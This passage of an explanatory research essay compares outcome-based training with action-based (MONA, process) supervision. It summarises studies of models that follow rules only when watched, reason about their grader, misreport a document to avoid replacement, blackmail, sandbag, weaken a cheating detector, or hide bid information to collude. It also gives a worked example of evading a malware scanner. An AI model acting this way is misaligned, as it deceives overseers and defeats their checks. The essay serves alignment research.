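where $R_{\text{watched}}$ and $R_{\text{unwatched}}$ are its average rewards in the two kinds of session. In training, $P(\text{unwatched})$ was zero. The second term vanished, and both policies earned the full reward.

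A tie doesn't explain why the gap grew, however. It probably grew because training reinforces the reasoning before a rewarded action as well as the action itself. The model made eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose that in one attempt the model writes that a reviewer is watching, expresses worry about future customers and sells the Pro plan, which earns a reward of 1. In the other seven it recommends the free plan and earns 0. The average reward is 1/8, so the Pro attempt scores 0.875 above average and the others 0.125 below. Training then makes everything in the Pro attempt more likely, including the sentence about the reviewer.

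The result then depends on why the model complied. A language model classified the reasoning behind monitored compliance before reinforcement learning in the sales environment. It attributed 71% of the model's compliance to protecting future help, and 75% of the control's to plain rule-following, which applies equally without a reviewer.

A neural network uses the same weights in monitored and unmonitored sessions, unlike a table with a separate entry for each situation, so compliance trained in monitored sessions can spread to unmonitored ones. In the environment with sensitive questions, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance had fallen below 10 points in three of the four runs by the eighteenth of twenty training steps. In the sales environment, the gap was still there at the end. The main results come from earlier checkpoints, chosen by a rule that stopped training once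 monitored compliance levelled off. A real developer might well stop there too, since the reward would have stopped rising, but longer training might have removed more of the gap.

The behaviour carried over to related situations. Models trained in one environment showed a gap in the other two. In two of the three environments, the researchers also put the news about the reviewer in a different file or in a sentence of the instructions, and it had the same effect. When the models had no information about monitoring, they broke the rule about half the time.

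It did not carry over to a self-preservation benchmark. In one test, the model had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Before reinforcement learning, the model with the implanted traits misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of trials, while the base model and the control never did. After reinforcement learning, its rate was 5–7.5%, depending on the environment. The model usually gave disruption to the executives it served as its reason for misreporting, and seldom its own survival. In a second test, it almost never took the chance to sabotage an evaluation.

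The replications on other models covered only the sales environment, and their results were mixed. With Qwen3.8-27B, the gap reached 96 points or more in three of four runs. However, the researchers classified the model's reasoning in two runs, and in one of them it mostly complied in order to follow the rule. Qwen3.5-397B started with a gap of 31 points and ended with 25, so training preserved the behaviour without amplifying it. Nemotron models mostly either failed to pick up the traits or complied in order to follow the rule.

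There are also reasons to be cautious about the main result. The researchers picked the traits because they expected oversight-conditional behaviour to follow from them, and they worded the users' requests to bring out reasoning about oversight. The control received far less training before reinforcement learning, so some of the difference might come from the amount of training rather than its content. The researchers have not yet checked their classifiers of the model's reasoning against human judgements. The experiment shows that a reward for following rules can strengthen oversight-conditional behaviour in a model that already leans towards it, but not how many ordinary models lean that way.

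### Would scoring actions have helped?

Nobody has repeated this experiment with action-based training, but the arithmetic suggests that the same problem would arise. Suppose the engineer scores each of the assistant's actions with a one-step horizon, but only in sessions that the assistant can tell are monitored. Her approval replaces the reward in the formula, but the term for unmonitored sessions is still missing because shortening the horizon doesn't change which situations training covers.

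The reward in the experiment was already short-term. It covered a single sale and did not depend on whether the model stayed in service. The model's concern for future customers came from the synthetic documents, so leaving later rewards out of training would not have removed it.

The engineer could mark down any action whose written reasoning mentions the reviewer. This might help, but it might also teach the assistant to leave the reviewer out of its writing. The engineer could also secretly score some sessions that look unmonitored. If one session in ten looked unmonitored and the assistant believed it, complying only when watched would earn 0.9 on average and no longer match the 1 earned by always complying. The assistant might then start following the rule everywhere, or it might learn to distrust signs that nobody is watching. Both would earn full marks until the assistant came across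 such a sign that it trusted.

### Reasoning about the grader

*Training Natural Schemers* deliberately gave its model knowledge of oversight. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how a commercial model, OpenAI's o3, came to reason about oversight without being given that knowledge. They looked at a part of o3's training that aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as hidden tests or how a grader probably works.

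During this training, the model went from writing that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of alignment tests to doing so in 20.6%, though it wasn't being trained on such tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

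Metagaming isn't necessarily harmful, and the overall rate of misaligned actions in the tests barely changed. The worry is that a model which behaves well because it expects a check may behave differently when it expects none. Later alignment training had uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming before → after | Misaligned actions before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
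| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row came from the model learning to act well for good reasons or learning to stop writing about the grader. Metagaming was rare in everyday use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

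It's hard to infer a motive from such reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the model making guess after guess about what its testers want it to think, until the text can be interpreted in almost any way. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes, as with the engineer's announcement about the council's archive. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test on checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that treated the new claim about the grader as established fact. If they had simply told the model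 what the grader would reward, it might have recognised a test.

One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
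|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. The documents set the grader against the leadership. If the documents had covered only the grader, the model might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing and changed its behaviour to please them.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, late checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did, while their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. The trend was weak or uncertain in some sets.

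This is the best evidence so far that training on results can make a language model pursue what it thinks the grader rewards. It comes from one model before its safety training, without a version trained on actions to compare it with. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, since both would follow the grader.

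### Training that carried over

If the same good behaviour can come from different motives, a developer might try to teach the motive directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic generated about 10,000 examples in which the model faced dilemmas like those in the test and did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the model explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it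 makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Other training generalised better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, rather than facing a dilemma itself. Training on this dataset matched the improvement from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

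In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues each used documents to give a model certain values and then applied reinforcement learning. The effects of the documents survived in both cases. One model ended up better behaved, and the other followed rules only when watched. This suggests that a model's motives before reinforcement learning affect what it learns from a reward, perhaps as much as the choice between scoring outcomes and scoring actions does.

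The Anthropic results are based on behaviour in tests, so they can't establish what the model wants. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Three predictions about motives

Researchers disagree about which motives training will favor as models become more capable. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests judging each motive by how well it would lead a model to behave in ways that get the motive selected. Even a strange long-term goal can do well by this standard, because a capable model with such a goal has a reason to score highly in training so that it can gain influence once developers deploy it.

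Byrnes, who doubted process-based supervision, makes the most pessimistic prediction. He argues that a reward which depends only on visible behaviour or its results will eventually produce a system that schemes. His reason is that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose breaking a rule gains the assistant 1 point if the engineer misses it and loses it 3 points if she notices. In half of all cases she would notice 90% of the time, and in the other half 10% of the time. The average scores are:

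- never breaking the rule: 0
- always breaking it: $0.5 \times (0.1 - 2.7) + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = -1$
- breaking it only when she is unlikely to notice: $0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.3) = 0.3$

The last policy earns more reward than the others, so training favors it more strongly than in *Training Natural Schemers*, where the policies tie. Byrnes doesn't expect traps to solve the problem. A prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to leave, and has only learned more about which attempts fail. He also doubts that simplicity will lead training to favor the simpler rule, since game-playing agents easily learn rules with exceptions.

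His argument is mainly about future systems that learn in a more brain-like way, though he thinks it also applies to language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. The argument should also apply to one-step approval if the engineer judges only what she can see.

One objection is that training rewards only tricks that succeed within the period it scores, so it doesn't tend to reward plans that take years. Byrnes answers that people make plans far longer than any period over which they have received rewards, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another objection is that overseers needn't catch everything, as long as the system can't exploit their mistakes systematically. A model might also try to manipulate people before it was good at it, and early penalties might then steer training away from manipulation. That depends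 on the model making clumsy attempts instead of waiting until it can succeed.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects a less ambitious kind of AI, the fitness-seeker. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the term for AIs that want to do well by the standards that select them. One might want high reward on the current episode, another might want training to reinforce each single action, and another might want developers to keep deploying it. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such systems are safer than schemers in some ways. Developers can often satisfy them with few resources, and their misbehaviour tends to be visible early. Two copies also don't necessarily share a goal, because each may care only about its own reward.

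They could still do serious damage. They would do good work only where someone might check it, which is a problem for safety research that is hard to check. Their motives may also be unstable. One copy might pick up an ambitious goal during a long task and pass it on to other copies through shared notes or memory.

If Redwood is right, training with a one-step horizon might produce a system that cares only about its score for the current action. That motive would be fairly safe while it lasted. But *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that a model that discovers reward-seeking may pursue reward beyond the current episode by default. Its example is a model that deliberately weakened a cheating detector, even though nobody was going to use the detector on that episode. The paper calls this weak evidence because the researchers had trained the model specifically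 to cheat.

A third view is that training mostly shapes habits, and the model needn't represent reward at all. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found some support for this. They trained two open-weight models on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat, and one often wrote "let's cheat" first. On new tasks the models cheated more than before training, but unevenly. They usually gave up after the first trick they came up with, and in one maze task they rarely looked for the file that showed how to get a high score. They showed almost no other misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, though they allow that longer training might have produced one.

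Højmark and colleagues appear to have tested the same two models, and their results suggest the opposite. For one choice of coding style on short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose only from 2 to 15. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could pursue a grader's approval in short programming tasks, which resemble its training, without looking for ways to earn reward everywhere else. If so, whether a model seeks reward would depend on the task.

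### What would separate them

The three accounts lead to different expectations once a model's beliefs or circumstances change. Roughly, they would be:

| Change | Habits | Pursuit of reward | Long-term goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Little change | Follows the new belief | Follows it while approval is useful |
| It is convinced that nobody will ever score or check its work | Carries on as before | Hard to predict, with no score to pursue | Turns to its own goal |
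| It can earn reward by reporting another copy's misbehaviour | Depends on similar cases in training | Reports the copy | May protect a copy that shares its goal |

The first test best separates habits from the other two accounts, and the third might separate reward-seekers from schemers. None of the tests is decisive. A system that wants developers to keep deploying it could behave much like a schemer in all of them. The second test is also hard to run, because a capable model may not believe that nobody is checking. When Højmark and colleagues questioned models directly, some recognised the choice between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted. A model in a test of shutdown resistance may likewise comply because it suspects it is being tested.

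Reflection may also change what a model believes and wants. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its approach leaves out the effect of reflection on a model's motives. Studying this effect would require testing the same system repeatedly over a long deployment, as it works and accumulates notes, because a single test at the end of training would miss it.

Researchers could test whether scoring actions changes a model's motives as well as its incentives. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one on total reward and the other with MONA, and then give both the invented documents about the grader. If only the copy trained on total reward became more inclined to follow the grader, the training method would be shaping what models pursue. If both did, one-step approval would probably be producing models that pursue approval, and the engineer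 would have to worry about what the assistant does when it thinks she isn't looking.

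## What does training on actions cost?

A copy of the assistant trained with MONA would probably do worse at some tasks than a copy trained on total reward. MONA's one-step training reinforces an action only if the overseer sees its value in advance, so it doesn't reinforce good strategies that nobody foresaw.

The best-known example of such a strategy is the 37th move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, so it didn't matter that an expert would have scored the move badly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA.

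The bridge report could suffer in the same way. Suppose the assistant could ask a fishing club for its old photographs, which happen to show how fast the piers have eroded. The photographs would add 0.8 to later scores, but the engineer sees no point in them and scores the request at 0.1. She scores the archive search at 0.5, so MONA trains the assistant to search the archive instead.

From the scores alone, this request looks much like rewording her checklist, which she scored at 0 but which would bring a reward of 1.0 later. In both cases, the later reward far exceeds her approval. In Go, a surprising move that wins is a good move, but when the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy that scores well may be good or may exploit a flaw in the reward. If a good surprise gains 0.3 and a bad one does damage worth 3, accepting surprises is worthwhile only when the good ones outnumber the bad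 by more than ten to one.

### Judging can be easier than doing

An assistant trained on actions may still do better than the engineer herself, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't write a novel, for example, may still know which of two plots is better. The loss from training on actions would be much greater if the assistant could never do better than the engineer.

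Suppose a calculation takes ten steps, and the engineer and the assistant each get a step right 80% of the time. Working alone, either of them finishes correctly about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If the assistant instead proposes several versions of each step and the engineer picks a correct one 97% of the time, together they finish correctly about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$). Training on her choices can teach the assistant to make them without her.

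This advantage lasts only while she can recognise a good step, and a wider search is more likely to find steps she misjudges. In some fields, people don't understand the steps well enough to score them. For example, a program can measure a computer chip's area and power consumption, but judging each decision in its layout takes detailed expert knowledge.

### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

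Researchers first measured the cost in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published the first comprehensive comparison of the two methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school problems, then measured how often its final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on at least one faulty step.

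For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The reward model was either an outcome model, trained on final answers, or a process model, trained on people's judgements of each step.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
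| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, but the reasoning was worse. One solution included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, that a man needs 12 face masks.

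The method in the last row is closest to one-step training. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, kept the one the process model rated highest, and continued from there, with each step treated as a separate episode. This barely reduced accuracy, since 12.9% and 12.7% are practically the same. The figures for faulty steps are noisier because they come from people checking 200 solutions per model.

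Training on actions took far more human supervision in the study by Uesato and colleagues. Final answers took one to four tokens per question, while full human solutions took hundreds. But the model trained on final answers agreed with people's judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, more often than it agreed with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other tasks, an undesirable step such as manipulating a user can improve the result, so the close match may not hold where safety matters most.

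Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels for a harder set of problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The resulting process model, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated the probability $p_t$ that each step was correct and scored a solution by the product:

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

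Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.17.

The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems when picking from many solutions to each. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The process and outcome models had been trained on different data, so the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions. Step-level labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think this is because these labels show where a solution went wrong, which an outcome model has to infer.

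Safety researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an "alignment tax". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a negative tax in mathematics, meaning that the safer method performed better, but said that nobody knew how far this would generalise.

That was a fair summary of how well the reward models judged solutions. But the experiment used them only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. The people labelling the steps also knew the correct final answer, which the engineer usually won't know.

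### The return to final answers

The reasoning models of 2025 made the negative tax look much less general. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from final answers, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American mathematics competition. Its reward came from fixed rules. A program checked the answer against the known solution or ran tests on the code, and a second reward of equal weight was for following the required format.

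DeepSeek gave three reasons for setting process reward models aside:

1. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models' labels may be unsatisfactory, and people can't label enough steps.
3. A model that trains against a learned judge ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge is expensive and complicates everything else.

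DeepSeek did find process models good at ranking several finished answers, which is the task Lightman and colleagues had tested. The two results are compatible because a model can be reliable at judging solutions that weren't optimised against it and still fail as a training target.

Step-level scores may also discourage useful mistakes. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a solution that goes wrong and then recovers would score badly, even though a final-answer reward would give it full marks. As it trained, R1-Zero began to write "wait" and reconsider its earlier work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that scoring each step would have prevented this self-correction from emerging. That is plausible for labels like those Uesato and colleagues used, but an overseer could also approve a step that corrects an earlier one.

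DeepSeek's approach had its own drawback, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. That reduction directly measures the performance lost by making reasoning easier for people to follow.

The choice of reward for mathematics matters less for manipulation than this history might suggest. The whole answer counts as a single step, and a program grades it by comparing numbers, so flattery can't affect the grade. Final-answer rewards conflict with a one-step horizon only when an agent acts over many turns.

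Rules also couldn't cover everything R1 had to do. For general requests, DeepSeek used learned models of helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on preferences could lead to reward hacking.

### What developers do in 2026

Training on automatically checkable rewards has become a standard part of building language models, according to *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026). DeepSeek says in the model card for its 2026 V4 series that it first trains separate experts in different domains, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merges their skills into one model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on the series, adds that for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its evaluation.

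This is one company's practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may not do the same. OpenAI hasn't published the training recipe for its o1 and o3 reasoning models, so claims that it used step-level rewards for them are inferences.

DeepSeek has also returned to judging the reasoning itself where checking the final answer isn't enough. A proof can reach the required conclusion and still be wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training one model to find flaws in whole proofs and rewarding another for proofs that pass its review. A further check tests whether the flaws reported by the first model are real.

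Other researchers have tried to make step-level feedback easier to obtain. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about solutions, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 85.2 on a test of finding faulty steps, beating an earlier 72-billion-parameter process model. The method builds on the effect Uesato and colleagues noticed, and the result weakens DeepSeek's second objection, at least in mathematics.

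The third objection has led researchers to combine the two kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a final-answer check is reliable but gives little information about individual steps, while a process model gives plenty but can be wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a process model may reward fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Its method subtracts the average process score of the wrong answers from each wrong answer's score, so scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Wrong answers then gain nothing as a group, but the model can still learn which attempts were better. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

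Such mixtures don't remove the incentive to influence a later judge, because training still credits an early step with the scores that follow it.

### Approval from a learned model

In the camera experiment, approval came from a policy that already solved the task. A developer who had such a policy wouldn't need to train another. A more realistic overseer would be a model that has learned to judge actions from examples.

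Heath tested this in 2026 by training two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the same for the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The figure in DeepMind's released data was 99.9% with exact approval.

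It is too early to conclude that learned approval causes this poor performance. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while DeepMind's runs had about a million. Most settings had a single run, and every run used the same small grid world. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task, or to hack, or neither. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole would struggle to exploit a blocked camera. Heath suggests that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach anything coherent.

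### When is the cost worth paying?

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They thought the possible harm was still limited and that developers could usually notice a reward hack and fix it. They recommended improving monitoring first.

They expect this to stop working as systems become more capable, particularly if developers use the monitor's verdicts in training. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers it can email ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If training penalises the agent for each detection, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward, because it doesn't look useful to the overseer. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They would therefore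 consider MONA sooner where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

One critic of this position doubts that long-horizon reward hacks will go unseen in the systems developers will use to speed up safety research. The critic thinks developers should work instead on other safeguards, such as using weaker models where possible, or on "control", which means measures designed to work even if a model tries to get around them. The critic would reconsider if MONA had very little downside, or if someone showed that it solved invisible problems with catastrophic consequences.

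A result in the MONA paper's appendix gives this doubt some support. The researchers had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning for a penny. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in the size of their bids, but eventually went back to competing, as agents trained with MONA did. The researchers attribute this to the difficult training set-up. Even so, an incentive to cheat over many steps didn't reliably produce cheating.

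Defenders of MONA reply that developers may see the failures without recognising their common cause. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs fail months later, the developers fix each bug and conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. If they also trained an agent with MONA, they might find that its code caused fewer bugs, which would justify the method's drawbacks even to someone unconcerned about catastrophes. Defenders also argue for practising early, because a developer who first tries MONA in an emergency will probably design the approval badly.

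Others object that the most valuable tasks won't divide into steps that anyone can judge, which was also Byrnes's main objection to process-based supervision. For example, the value of today's experiment in a research programme might depend on a year of the agent's accumulated notes. If these critics are right, the problem is worse than reduced performance, because one-step approval would work least well on the tasks that give an agent the most time to influence its judges.

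We can't tell from the existing experiments how much training on actions reduces performance. MONA's tests with language models had two steps each, and in the programming task the MONA models did better than the ordinary ones on the measure that mattered, the quality of their code. A useful estimate would require testing agents on long, realistic tasks, with approval from an overseer who doesn't already know how to do them.

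### How long should a step be?

A developer can reduce review time by making each step longer. Suppose a bridge report takes 200 actions. If the engineer spends three minutes judging each one, she needs ten hours. If she instead judges blocks of ten actions for ten minutes each, she needs three hours and twenty minutes. The assistant also has more freedom to find methods she wouldn't have suggested. But one block could now contain both the one-sided appendix and the draft that benefits from it.

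Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, but even one unit may be too long for the overseer to judge safely.

Another option is to keep the steps short and count a few later rewards. In MONA's version of this, training chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\Big]$$

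The rewards for the current step and the next $M$ steps count directly, and the overseer's approval of the step after those stands in for all later rewards.

A cutoff differs from discounting, which gives later rewards less weight but never zero. Suppose the final rating of the bridge report arrives three steps after the summary. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no cutoff, the rating counts for 73% of its value, so the slanted summary scores higher than the honest one, 7.4 to 4.6. With $M = 2$, the rating falls outside the window. If the engineer's approval at the end of the window is the same either way, the honest summary scores higher, 1 to 0.8.

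The cutoff is imperfect because the windows overlap. With $M = 2$, the summary's window includes the reward two steps later. The window for the action taken at that point includes the final rating, so the rating can shape that action. The action then affects its own immediate reward, which counts towards the summary. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects of this overlap are hard to predict, though they expect them to be milder than those of ordinary long-horizon training.

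A developer could also leave the assistant free to explore within each step. One suggestion is to let it reason privately before every action. The overseer would score only the action, while a monitor would read the reasoning for signs of trickery. Scoring the reasoning as well might teach the assistant to hide its tricks.

The immediate reward can also come from checkable results. A program could check the assistant's stress calculations, while the engineer scores its choice of which calculations to run. The assistant might then discover a calculation method that she would never have thought of, as long as the method fits within a single step.
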